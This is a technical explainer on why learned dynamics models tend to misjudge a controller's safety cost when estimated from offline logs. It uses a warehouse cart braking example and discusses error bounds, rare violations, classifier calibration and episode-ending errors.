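One way to avoid feeding predictions back into the model is to predict many steps at once. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) does this for robot control, with a model that takes the current state and a list of planned actions and outputs all the resulting states together. Luo and colleagues caution that predictions over several steps are harder to learn and can have larger errors. Evaluation poses an additional problem, because a controller that chooses each aim after seeing the last stop has no list of actions to give the model in advance.

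A small error in position also doesn't guarantee a small error in safety cost. The cost bound of Asadi and colleagues applies only if the reward changes gradually with the state, but the cart's cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the 1.0 m line. Without random scatter in where the cart stops, moving the stop by 1 mm can change the violation probability of one approach from 0 to 1. Scatter makes this probability change more gradually. With a spread of 5 cm, moving the average stop by 1 mm changes it by at most 0.8 percentage points.

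### One-step errors of the wrong kind

According to Jiang, the lemma's linear growth is generally the best one can hope for when learning from single transitions. Model-based methods still have a bad reputation for compounding errors, which Jiang attributes to training that often controls the wrong kind of one-step error. The lemma requires this error to be small in total variation. In theory, likelihood training of a probabilistic model achieves that, given enough data and a model that can represent the truth. In practice, many researchers train a deterministic model to reduce the squared distance between the predicted and real next state. A predicted camera image can be very close to the real one by this measure and still be one the camera could never record.

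*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) illustrates how errors grow with a game called Shooter, in which the player fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves back and forth. The model predicts each pixel from the current image alone, so when a bullseye is in the middle, the model can't predict which way it will move. It can predict everything else perfectly, and it has the lowest one-step error possible for a model of this form. But its first wrong bullseye produces an image that could never occur in the game. Since no such image was in the training data, the next prediction is worse, and within a few steps whole targets disappear. A model of the cart can also produce impossible states, such as one in which the brakes have become less worn between two approaches.

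Talvitie also shows a model that has the same one-step errors on real images but makes reasonable predictions from impossible images, and its rollouts remain useful. This complicates Jiang's account a little, because a model's ability to recover from a mistake matters as well as the first mistake. One training method encourages recovery by running the model alongside the real system and training it to predict the correct next state from its own flawed one. Talvitie's guarantee for this method covers only deterministic systems and policies that ignore the state. When outcomes are random, the method can penalize a perfect model. For example, if the real coin lands heads and the simulated coin lands tails, every later prediction of tails counts as an error.

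Scoring a model on costs over many steps, instead of on states, has a similar problem, which Jiang's counterexample, adapted here to the cart, illustrates. The floor is wet or dry with equal probability. Soft braking causes a violation on a wet floor, hard braking causes one on a dry floor, and the logged braking was random. A correct model samples the floor condition itself, and its sample differs from the logged condition half the time, so its mean squared error is 1/2. A false model has a single medium floor where either kind of braking has a cost of 1/2, and its mean squared error is 1/4. Training would therefore select the false model, which would predict a cost of 1/2 both for a controller that always brakes correctly for the floor, whose true cost is 0, and for one that always brakes wrongly, whose true cost is 1.

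### Errors in the cost and errors in the dynamics

So far the model has known the cost of each state. If it has to learn the cost too, that error enters differently. Timor and colleagues give a bound with a separate term for each. With $\varepsilon_c$ the largest error in the per-step cost, $\Delta$ the largest error in the next state, and $L_c$ the Lipschitz constant of the cost,

$$|J_{\hat p}(\pi)-J_c(\pi)|\le\frac{\varepsilon_c}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma L_c(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma K(1+L_\pi))}\,\Delta.$$

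Errors in the predicted cost add up over the effective horizon, while the dynamics also amplify errors in the predicted next state. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) similarly distinguishes giving the wrong response in the right state from being in the wrong state. Timor and colleagues' bound holds only if $\gamma K(1+L_\pi)<1$. They leave open the case where this product is at least 1, which probably includes many systems that are hard to control.

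The bound held in all 525 artificial test cases with deterministic dynamics, and in a few the actual error came within 0.1% of it. But in the median case, the bound was 29 times the actual error on one benchmark and 286 times on the other.

They also measured how quickly each error falls with more data. In one artificial environment, the dynamics error was proportional to $N^{-0.11}$ and the reward error to $N^{-0.96}$, where $N$ is the number of training samples. At those rates, doubling the data roughly halves the reward error, but halving the dynamics error takes more than 500 times the data. A gap this large would favor spending most of the effort on the dynamics, but it is not a general law. In the linear control systems they tested separately, both errors fell at nearly the same rate, with exponents close to $-1$. The gap is also little evidence of how quickly the error would fall for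 a cost that is zero in almost every logged transition.

### A bound on size does not give the direction

All of these bounds limit the absolute error. A bound can still show that a policy is within its budget if the estimate plus the bound is below that budget. If the estimate is 0.3% and the error is at most 0.5 points, the true cost is at most 0.8%, so the controller meets a 1% budget. But with a bound of 4.4 points, or even 2, the true cost could be above or below 1%, and the bound doesn't show which is more likely.

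The exact sum at the start of the derivation has a sign. The estimate is too low when the model gives too little probability to next states with a high remaining cost, and too high when it gives them too much. Taking absolute values removes the sign. Lobel and Parr's two-state example can also be reversed. If the real system moves to the zero-cost state while the model predicts that it stays in the costly one, the error has the same size but the estimate is too high.

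The cart's learned spread of 5 cm may be too small or too large. If the true spread is 6 cm, the estimated safety cost of 0.16% is too low. If the true spread is 4.17 cm, the one-step error is the same 0.088, but the true safety cost is 0.004%, so the estimate is about 40 times too high. The direction of the error depends on how the cart behaves near the edge, where the operator's logs contain almost no stops.

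## Why does the estimate tend to be too low where the logs are thin?

A careful behavior policy avoids dangerous states, so its logs contain few of them. The learned model has to predict what happens in those states from mostly safe transitions. As a result, a rollout that should end in an accident may instead return to harmless states that are common in the logs. This is the main reason to expect an estimated safety cost to be too low more often than too high.

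*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. A world model learns from images and steering commands, but the training data contain no examples of the car entering one failure region. When given commands that would take the car into that region, the model predicts images in which the car jumps to a safe place. A rollout like this would add nothing to the estimated safety cost.

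The same researchers tested several ways of detecting such moments, using logs of 1,000 safe drives and no failures. One method checked whether the predicted state looked familiar, and the resulting safety monitor classified 44% of the unsafe states as safe. Checking the combination of state and action reduced this to 12%. The model may turn unfamiliar situations into familiar-looking predictions, which would explain the difference.

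Training does little to correct errors in rare states, because the training loss, like the held-back score, is an average over the logged data. If the cart's operator avoids the loading dock when it rains, only 1% of the logged approaches may be on a wet floor, while 40% of the controller's approaches will be. A model can then be badly wrong on wet floors and still score well.

### A log without violations

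Even a model that simply counts violations will usually underestimate a rare danger. Suppose the logs record the floor condition and contain 200 wet approaches. On a wet floor, the true probability of a violation is 0.1% per approach, whoever drives, and dry approaches carry no risk. The controller makes 20 wet approaches per shift, so its true safety cost is

$$1-0.999^{20}\approx 2.0\%,$$

twice the budget. The model estimates the violation rate as the number of logged violations divided by 200. These are the possible results:

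| Violations in the log | Share of such logs | Fitted rate per wet approach | Estimated safety cost per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 1.0% | 18% |
| 3 or more | 0.1% | 1.5% or more | 26% or more |

On average, the fitted rate is correct, at 0.1%, and the estimated safety cost is nearly correct, at 1.9%. But no single log of this size can give an estimate close to the true 2%. Most logs give an estimate of zero, and the rest overstate the risk by a factor of nearly five or more.

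The warehouse has only one log, and it has an 82% chance of approving a controller that exceeds the budget. The simulation results wouldn't reveal the problem, because the standard error would be exactly zero if no rollout contained a violation. The warehouse would need about 3,000 wet approaches to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

### Smoothing toward safe neighbors

Sampling error depends on luck, since another log might have contained a violation, but smoothing can bias the estimate in the same direction in every log. A neural network fits one function to all the inputs rather than keeping a separate count for wet floors, and regularization (anything in training that favors simpler functions) discourages sharp differences between similar inputs.

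Pooling the 200 wet approaches with 800 similar dry ones, none of which ended in a violation, crudely imitates this. The fitted rate for wet floors then averages 0.02% instead of 0.1%. At that rate, the estimated safety cost is 0.4% per shift, well within the budget. A log with one violation gives an estimate of 2.0%, which happens to be right, and only the 1.7% of logs with two or more violations give too high an estimate.

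A hundred times as much data in the same proportions would remove most of the sampling error, but the fitted rate would still be about 0.02% unless the model learned to separate wet floors from dry ones. A flexible network should eventually do so, given enough violations on wet floors. Pooling is reasonable in itself, because it reduces the influence of chance and would be correct if the floor made no difference.

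Far from the training data, a network may almost ignore its input. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as images and texts become less familiar, predictions tend toward a constant close to the best one a network could choose for the training data without seeing the input. They found this pattern across eight datasets and three loss functions. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, so that the network's fixed terms dominate the output.

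If the cart's model predicts a mean and a spread, its best constant prediction is the mean and spread of all the logged stops, about 0.5 m and 5 cm. A model that had reverted completely to this constant would predict stops around 0.5 m even when the controller aims for 0.8 m. A violation would then be ten standard deviations from the predicted mean.

Kang and colleagues report exceptions to this tendency, such as inputs designed to fool the network, and they studied high-dimensional inputs rather than models of dynamics. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization layers instead continue the last linear trend. The cart's model seems more likely to do this because it has only a few inputs. It might correctly predict an average stop of 0.8 m but miss the wider scatter on the steel plate near the edge. *Exactness at Inference* also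 describes reversion to a constant as more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an extreme one.

### Models used away from their training data

In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) examine what happens when a policy leaves the trajectories its world model was trained on, which they call the out-of-trajectory problem. In their first example, the behavior policy almost never takes an action that leads to a region where every reward is negative. Errors in that region have almost no effect on the training loss, so the model can assign a reward of 20 to a state there. A policy optimized in the model then goes to that region. The example shows how a large error can remain after training, but the researchers chose the value 20, and a model could just as well underestimate the reward there.

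Their second example gives a reason to expect an optimistic estimate. An agent usually arrives in one state but, with a small probability $\epsilon$, arrives in another that the model represents in the same way. One action earns $+2$ in the common state and $-2/\epsilon$ in the rare one, and the behavior policy seldom takes it. If $\epsilon$ is 1% and the behavior policy takes the action once in 1,000 episodes, then 10,000 logged episodes contain about ten trials in the common state and, with 90% probability, none in the rare state. The log then contains only rewards of $+2$ for this action, although always taking it would lose 0.02 per episode on average.

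Delgrange and colleagues also prove a bound on the model's error for policies close to the behavior policy. For safety cost, it becomes

$$|J_{\hat p}(\pi)-J_c(\pi)|\le \bar T\,\frac{L_c/\gamma+K L_p}{1/D-\gamma}.$$

Here $\bar T$ is the average episode length under the behavior policy, and $L_c$ and $L_p$ are the model's average errors in cost and next state on that policy's data. $K$ measures how strongly an error in the state can affect later costs. $D$ is the largest factor by which the candidate policy increases the probability of any action, and the theorem requires $D < 1/\gamma$.

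With $\gamma=0.99$, that limit is about 1.01. If the operator aimed for 0.8 m on 5% of his approaches, the theorem would cover a controller that does so on no more than 5.05%. A controller that always does so is far outside the theorem's range. Like the simulation lemma, the bound doesn't determine whether the estimate is too high or too low.

The experiments in *Deep SPI* don't establish the direction of the error either. In a small maze modelled on the second example, a standard learning algorithm merged the two critical states and reached a return of about 4.8, while the new method kept them separate and reached about 8. The new method also did well on randomized versions of 57 Atari games, but there the agent kept collecting new data with its current policy, which offline estimation doesn't allow.

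Seo and colleagues measured the effect of failures in the logs more directly. They started with 1,000 expert drives that avoided both the obstacle and any state from which a collision was inevitable, then added random drives, some of which crashed. On each dataset they trained a safety filter, a program that overrides any action that the model predicts would make failure unavoidable. One version relied on the model's predictions alone, while the other also treated highly uncertain predictions as failures. Each score below is the average of the share of safe states classified as safe and the share of unsafe states classified as unsafe, so a filter that classifies every state as safe scores 0.50.

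| Random drives added | Failures in the data | Plain filter | Filter that treats uncertainty as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 6.7% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With 50 random drives, the plain filter classified 30% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for the other version. This is good evidence that a lack of failures in the data makes model-based judgments too optimistic. But the comparison doesn't isolate the error in the dynamics, because adding random drives also enlarged the dataset and gave the failure classifier more examples. The filter also predicts whether any actions could still prevent a crash, rather than how often a particular candidate policy would crash.

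Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, with about 2,000 training runs across 31 simulated tasks, mostly robot movement and manipulation. They trained three kinds of agent with the same world-model method, DreamerV3. The active agent collected its own data as it learned. The passive agent collected no data and had the active agent's complete log from the start. The tandem agent received the same training batches as the active agent in the same order, and differed from it only in the random starting values of its networks.

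Both offline agents generally did worse than the active agent and had larger prediction errors in their own test episodes. In a maze, the researchers counted how many visits the logs recorded to each place along an agent's final route. The median was 650 for the active agent, 54.5 for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent. Neither offline agent reached the goal. At one point the passive agent's model produced an image with the agent near the goal when it was really in an unfamiliar part of the maze, an error much like the simulated car's jump.

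The offline agents also predicted high returns for episodes that earned little, which is similar to underestimating a cost. The active agent was less prone to this because when its model overestimated returns somewhere, the policy went there and collected data that corrected the model. But these policies were trained inside the same models that overestimated their returns, so they may have learned to exploit the models' errors, which a candidate policy designed elsewhere wouldn't have done. Giving the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's model at every step didn't remove the performance gap, so the world model was only part of the problem.

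When the passive agent learned only from the second half of the log, after the active agent had become skilled, its performance fell and its prediction errors grew. A log from a skilled and careful operator may therefore be a poor basis for judging a controller that behaves differently. Adding 10% of data from the passive agent's own policy largely restored performance, and collecting such data only when prediction errors were high required 5.67% on average. For a safety estimate, this remedy would mean running the candidate policy before knowing whether it is safe.

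### When the error goes the other way

No theorem says that the estimate must be too low. The tendency depends on several conditions:

- The behavior policy avoided danger, or the log leaves accidents out.
- The candidate policy reaches states that the log barely covers.
- Those states are more dangerous than the logged states from which the model generalizes.
- The model fills the gaps with outcomes typical of the log, and its errors don't create enough false accidents to make up for the missing ones.

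The way people collect data can make the estimate too high instead. Suppose the operator works on wet floors until his first violation and then never again. Every log then contains exactly one violation, however few approaches came before it. With a true rate of 0.1%, the fitted rate averages 0.69%, and about 63% of these logs give a rate that is too high. A database that stores every accident but only a sample of ordinary shifts would have the same effect unless the analyst corrected for it. Smoothing then raises the estimate too, because a safe state surrounded by logged failures looks dangerous.

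Drifting predictions can also produce simulated accidents that would never happen in reality. If the model slightly overestimates brake wear on every approach, the simulated brakes may be worn out by the end of a shift, and the simulated cart will overshoot even though the real brakes would have held. Estimates for very safe policies are especially prone to this kind of error. If a policy's true safety cost is 0.1%, the estimate can be at most 0.1 percentage points too low but many points too high.

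The estimate also depends on the model's default for unfamiliar situations. A common statistical correction adds one imaginary violation and one imaginary safe approach to the counts. In the wet-floor example, a log with no violations then gives a rate of 1/202 and an estimated safety cost of 9.4%, instead of zero. With this correction, the warehouse would not approve the controller, but it would also reject one whose true safety cost was well below 1%.

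Seo and colleagues' filter has a similar default, and its errors depend on the level of uncertainty that counts as failure. With the logs of 1,000 safe drives, their calibrated threshold led the filter to classify 5% of unsafe states as safe and 7% of safe states as unsafe. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states classified as safe to 56%, while lowering it by 0.3 increased the share of safe states classified as unsafe to 15%. Too much caution also made a simulated robot arm run out of time more often when it had to pull the middle block out of a stack. With the plain filter, 30% of attempts failed and 1% ran out of time. A filter using a cruder measure of uncertainty reduced failures to 18%, but 28% of attempts ran out of time.

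Treating unfamiliar situations as dangerous works only if the model's uncertainty rises where its predictions are wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a model on 1,500 simulated drives and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. They measured uncertainty by how much several networks disagreed, as Seo and colleagues had done. The disagreement stayed low even inside the zone, so the filter that relied on it reacted too late and the car hit an obstacle.

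## Can a model learn violations and episode endings that the logs rarely show?

At each step, a rollout needs the next state, the cost, and whether the episode has ended. For the cart, the 1.0 m rule gives the cost, but many other systems have no such rule. A patient's predicted blood pressure doesn't determine whether the patient dies, so the model has to learn the probability of death from labels in the logs. Rare violations are a problem whether the cost comes from a rule or has to be learned.

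### A known rule or a learned cost

A known rule adds no error of its own, but small errors in the predicted state near the boundary can greatly change the estimated safety cost. Suppose the model predicts that the controller's stops average 0.80 m, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, when they really average 0.83 m. The estimated safety cost is 0.16%, but the true one is 1.7%. The same 3 cm error around 0.5 m, where nearly all the logged stops are, would make no difference to the estimate.

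The rule may also need information that the state doesn't contain, in which case a better dynamics model wouldn't help. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, give the example of a simulated walking robot with a speed limit. The limit applies to the robot's speed during a step, but the recorded state contains only its speed at the end. A rule that flagged any speed above 95% of the limit caught 98 of 100 known violations, and lowering the threshold to 90% caught 99. The cart would have the same problem if it slid to 1.02 m and rolled back to 0.98 m before the log recorded its position.

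Where there is no rule, the usual substitute is a classifier, a network that takes a state and an action and outputs the probability of a violation. Suppose one logged step in 1,000 is a violation. A classifier that never predicts one is right 99.9% of the time, and every policy then has an estimated safety cost of zero. Using the output as a probability, instead of rounding it to yes or no, avoids that particular failure. But a network that has learned nothing about what causes violations will output 0.001 in every state. Over 50 steps this gives

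$$1-0.999^{50}\approx 4.9\%$$

for the safest candidate policy and the most dangerous one alike.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) studies episodes that an outside observer can cut short. Positive examples are scarce in this setting because each stopped episode supplies only one, while an uninterrupted episode of 50 steps supplies 50 negative ones. The method treats a stop as the result of costs that build up over a window of recent steps. A classifier that receives only the current state can't learn, for example, that a supervisor stops the cart after three hard brakings in a row.

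The classifier is trained on real states, but in a rollout it also receives predicted ones. Even a model that is accurate on every real state can therefore be wrong late in a rollout, as Song and Cai point out for learned rewards.

### Balanced training and its correction

A common response to rare violations is to balance the classes. Engineers give violations more weight in training, duplicate them, or discard most of the safe examples. This makes violations count for as much as safe steps, but it also changes the meaning of the output. Giving violations $w$ times the weight multiplies the odds of a violation, $p/(1-p)$, by $w$. An output of $q$ therefore stands for a true probability of

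$$p=\frac{q}{q+w(1-q)}.$$

If violations are 1 in 1,000, balancing requires $w=999$:

| Output after balanced training | True probability per step |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

If the output is 0.5 throughout a 50-step episode, the estimated safety cost is 4.9% with the correction and about 100% without it, because practically every uncorrected rollout contains a violation.

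*Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) applies this kind of correction to a world model of the Atari game Boxing. The researchers gave episode endings 1,000 times the weight of other steps, so they began the correction by subtracting $\log 1000$ from the predicted log-odds. They then adjusted the probabilities further on 35 held-out episodes and checked the result on 35 others. To pass, a model's average predicted ending rate had to be between a quarter of the observed rate and four times that rate, and its probability scores could be up to 25% worse than those of a constant prediction. These limits may be fine for training a policy to play Boxing, which was the paper's purpose, but they are too loose to be useful for the warehouse. If the true rate were 1%, an estimate of 0.25% or 4% could pass.

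The formula assumes that balancing changes only the proportions of the two classes. SMOTE, which creates artificial rare examples by interpolating between real ones, also changes what the rare examples look like. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) found that the formula doesn't work for SMOTE. Recalibrating on held-out data did work, reducing the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.061 to 0.021.

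Discarding common examples did far more damage in Liu's tests. On a dataset with 70 common examples for each rare one, the gap rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Discarding left only about 50 training examples, and Liu attributes most of the damage to the small sample. But the control experiment's sample was equally small and also balanced, so it can't separate the effects of sample size and balancing.

Recalibration has limits too. The standard method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve that converts scores to probabilities. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) concludes that Platt scaling is generally a poor choice for a model trained after discarding common examples, unless it would also have worked for a model trained on all the data. A more flexible curve can do better, but probably needs more violations to fit. The logs contain only the behavior policy's violations,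 so a recalibrated classifier can still be badly wrong in states that policy rarely visited.

### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

Good ranking is not enough for a classifier of states, just as it is not enough for estimates of whole policies. ROC-AUC, the most common score for classifiers, measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher output than a randomly chosen safe step, so multiplying all the predicted odds by 999 doesn't change it. A safety cost depends on the probabilities themselves, so the classifier has to be calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the steps with a predicted risk of 1% should be violations.

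In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) measured both properties on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They trained models on the original data and on data balanced 1:1 by three methods, then tested them on patients in the original proportions. One model predicted undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of the people had. Balancing its training data by discarding people without diabetes left its ROC-AUC at 0.83 but raised its Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, from 0.027 to 0.184. That is worse than the 0.038 it would have scored by predicting 4% for everyone.

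Across all datasets and models, the typical change in ROC-AUC was 0.01 or less, while the Brier score typically rose by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) had already reported such harm for logistic regression in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. Andersen and colleagues recommend training on the original data where possible, which seems a sensible default for a cost model too. However, they didn't test recalibration methods comprehensively, and even their rarest outcome occurred in nearly 2% of cases, far more often than 1 in 1,000.

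### False and missed endings

A model can learn to predict episode endings along with its other outputs. The world model in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) predicts the reward, the next image and whether the episode has ended, and its simulated games of Breakout end when the player misses the ball. Game logs contain many such endings, but nearly every shift in the cart's logs ends because the cart has finished its 50 approaches. If the log marks the last approach as an ending and the state doesn't include the approach number, the model learns that any approach has a 2% chance of being the last.

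False endings lower the estimate by removing later opportunities for a violation. If each step has a probability $f$ of a false ending, the expected number of steps in a rollout is

$$\frac{1-(1-f)^T}{f}.$$

With $f=1\%$ and $T=50$, this is 39.5 steps, so the rollouts lose about 21% of the exposure. A controller with a true safety cost of 1.2% would have an estimate of about 0.95%, just inside the budget. At the 2% rate learned from time limits, the loss is 36%. The loss is also greatest at late steps. Even with $f=1\%$, only 61% of rollouts reach the 50th approach, when the brakes are most worn. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* avoids this error by counting only a real game-over as termination.

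*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) deals with noisy predictions of when a simulated humanoid falls. The method gives later steps in a rollout less weight as the accumulated probability of a fall increases, instead of ending the rollout at a predicted fall. This makes the results less erratic but doesn't remove bias, because a false 1% fall probability at each step still reduces the total weight by the same 21%.

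The direction of the error depends on what would have followed the ending. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for reward and imitation learning, includes a test for algorithms that wrongly assign ended episodes a value of zero. This makes ending an episode look better than continuing if all other steps have negative rewards, and worse if they have positive ones. A safety cost is never negative, so ending an episode at no cost can only lower the total. The exception is an ending that is itself a violation, because a model that wrongly predicts a crash adds a cost that doesn't exist.

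A model that misses episode endings can overestimate the safety cost. Suppose half the cart's shifts stop after 25 approaches because the battery is flat. The true average is 37.5 approaches per shift, but a model that never predicts a flat battery simulates 50, so it overestimates a small safety cost by about a third. The model can also predict a violation but fail to end the shift. For a controller whose stops scatter by 10 cm, the probability of a violation is 68% per shift, but rollouts that continue after each violation would count 1.14 violations per shift. At a true safety cost of 0.16%, the same mistake would hardly matter because second violations would be very rare. If the cost is attached to the ending, as with a death, a model that misses the ending also leaves out the cost, and the estimate is too low.

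### Logs that stop too soon

Statisticians call a record censored if it stops before the outcome of interest is known. A log that stops at the first violation is complete enough to estimate the probability of a violation, but it is censored for total harm because it omits what happens afterwards. The cart may stop at 1.05 m or roll on into a truck, and the model would have to extrapolate beyond the logs to predict which.

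Stopping just before the violation is more dangerous. Xue and colleagues point out that people who collect robot data often intervene when the robot is about to hit something. The last recorded state is then safe, even though inertia would have carried the robot into the obstacle. Suppose a supervisor presses the emergency stop whenever the cart passes 0.9 m too fast, and the log records the end of the shift at zero cost. A model fitted to this log would end its rollouts at zero cost where an unsupervised cart would go over the line.

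The engineer could count every intervention as a violation, which would make the estimate too high if the cart would sometimes have stopped in time. Or the engineer could remove the ending label and let the rollout continue, but the model would then have to extrapolate, since the logs don't show what comes next. Either choice seems better than treating the intervention as a safe ending.

### Two methods for scarce violations or labels

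Two recent methods are meant to make up for how rarely the logs show violations and episode endings. Researchers tested how well both methods train safe policies, but not how accurately they estimate a given policy's safety cost.

PROCO, a method from Xue and colleagues, generates unsafe examples from logs that contain none. The researchers give a large language model a written description of the safety constraint and instruct it to write a cautious cost rule. They then check the rule on up to 100 known unsafe examples and on the safe logs. It should flag all the unsafe examples and between 10% and 30% of the states in the safe logs. If it fails, they give the language model the result and ask for a revision, up to ten times. In one task, the real constraint was to stay at least 0.3 m from a hazard. The first rule flagged 2% of safe states and the next flagged 40%, so the language model's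 final rule used a distance of 0.45 m.

The researchers also fit an ensemble of dynamics models to the safe logs. Starting from logged states, they simulate a single step with random noise added to the action, and label the result unsafe if any of the five best models predicts a state that the rule flags. They use these simulated violations to train a safer policy.

They tested PROCO on 17 simulated tasks, 12 in navigation and 5 with speed limits, by adding it to three existing methods. Each policy's score was its average cost on a scale where 1 or less counted as safe:

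| Existing method | Average cost alone | Average cost with PROCO | Safe tasks alone | Safe tasks with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 0.69 | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| LSPC | 6.99 | 1.44 | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 |

The added safety came with a drop in FISOR's average normalized reward, from 0.50 to 0.14. Longer rollouts made the policies less safe in the navigation tasks, where the dynamics were harder to learn.

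PROCO's cautious rule would be a bad way to estimate a safety cost. If it wrongly flagged each safe state with an independent 10% probability, a perfectly safe policy would have a 99.5% chance of at least one flagged state in 50 steps. An evaluator could restore the real 0.3 m limit to the rule, but would still depend on a dynamics model never trained on an unsafe state. The closest test of accuracy compared PROCO's classifications of which states could still avoid a violation with those of a model trained on many unsafe examples. PROCO almost never classified a state as safe when the other model classified it as unsafe. But the other model was also learned, and the comparison covered whether some policy could avoid a violation, not how often a particular policy would cause one.

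Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, address a different shortage. Their logs contain many violations but only one label per episode, which marks where a monitor stopped it. They train a network to predict the episode's total cost, $\hat C$, from the states and actions so far. The cost of a step is the change in that prediction:

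$$\tilde c_t=\hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1},\qquad \hat C_{-1}=0.$$

If the prediction jumps from 0.1 to 0.6 when the cart's brakes overheat, that step receives a cost of 0.5, even if the violation comes two approaches later. A correction at the last step makes the costs add up exactly to the labelled total.

Gelo and colleagues used policies trained without regard to safety to generate 5,000 episodes for each of two simulated tasks, driving on a highway and moving a robot arm past a hazard. Each unsafe episode stopped at its first violation. The new method reduced violation rates roughly fivefold. In the driving task, it also outperformed both training on the single labels and a classifier designed for imbalanced data, with no statistically significant loss of reward. It was less sensitive than those baselines to moving the stop labels by up to 15 steps or reversing 20% of the episodes' safety labels.

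The last-step correction can't be applied in a rollout, however, because it requires the episode's true label, which a simulated episode doesn't have. Without the correction, the step costs add up to the network's final prediction, $\hat C_{T-1}$, rather than the exact total, so spreading the cost over the steps makes the estimated total no more accurate than that prediction.

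## What is lost when the model predicts the average outcome?

A model can have the right cost rule and the right episode endings and still miss most accidents, because of how it represents chance. The problem is clearest in a deterministic model trained on squared error. If $m$ is the true average of the next state $s'$ and $f$ is the prediction, the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s'-f)^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}(s')+(m-f)^2.$$

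The variance doesn't depend on $f$, so training can only move $f$ toward $m$. The model learns the average outcome but not how outcomes vary around it. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in weather forecasting. A model trained on squared error predicts extremes that are too mild because of its training objective, however good the model is.

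### The cost of the mean and the mean of the cost

A rollout applies the cost rule to the predicted state. If that state is an average, the simulation computes $c(\mathbb{E}[s'])$, whereas the safety cost requires $\mathbb{E}[c(s')]$. Jensen's inequality relates the two for any convex cost, meaning one whose graph never bends downward:

$$c(\mathbb{E}[s'])\le\mathbb{E}[c(s')].$$

If damage grows with the square of the overshoot, the cost is convex, so a model that predicts the correct average can't overestimate the expected damage of a step. The cart's cost is not convex because it jumps from 0 to 1, so the error can go either way. Suppose stops have a standard deviation of 6 cm. If the controller aims for 1.02 m, the average stop is a violation, so the model predicts a violation every time, but the true probability is 63%. If the controller aims for 0.8 m, the model predicts no violations.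 Few engineers would propose a controller whose average stop is a violation, so the model will usually underestimate the cost.

This table adds a mean-predicting model to the earlier example of the controller that aims for 0.8 m:

| Source of the stops | Standard deviation | Violations per approach | Shifts with a violation | Within the 1% budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cart | 6 cm | 0.043% | 2.1% | No |
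| Model with too small a spread | 5 cm | 0.003% | 0.16% | Yes |
| Model that predicts the mean | 0 cm | 0% | 0% | Yes |

The controller is approved if the fitted spread is below about 5.65 cm, so underestimating the true spread by 6% is enough to approve it. Even with 200 logged stops at 0.8 m, sampling error alone would put the fitted spread below 5.65 cm about 12% of the time, and the operator's logs contain almost no such stops. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) warn in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* that a network's predicted variance can take arbitrary values for unfamiliar inputs.

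A mean-predicting model is hard to fix by adding noise afterwards. Squared-error training is equivalent to fitting a normal distribution with a fixed variance, but as Chua and colleagues explain, that variance is unrelated to how random the system is. *Learning to Emulate Chaos* (2026) also finds that squared error becomes a worse training objective as rollouts get longer in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow quickly.

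### The right spread with the wrong shape

A model that predicts only the average outcome can give the wrong safety cost, and so can a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance. Suppose a self-driving car crosses a junction, and another car is equally likely to cross 3 seconds before it or yield and cross 3 seconds after it. The cars never collide. But in the average of the two outcomes they arrive at the same moment, so a model that outputs the mean predicts a collision in every rollout. A normal distribution with the correct mean and variance puts the cars within a second of each other 26% of the time.

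Uneven outcomes can produce the opposite error. Suppose the self-driving car merges into a lane where nine drivers in ten leave a gap of 20 m and the tenth leaves none. The average gap is 18 m, with a standard deviation of 6 m. A normal distribution with those values gives a 0.4% chance of a gap under 2 m, but the true chance is 10%. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) shows that training on absolute error instead of squared error doesn't solve the problem, because the model then predicts the median. The median gap here is 20 m, so the simulation would leave out the driver who doesn't yield.

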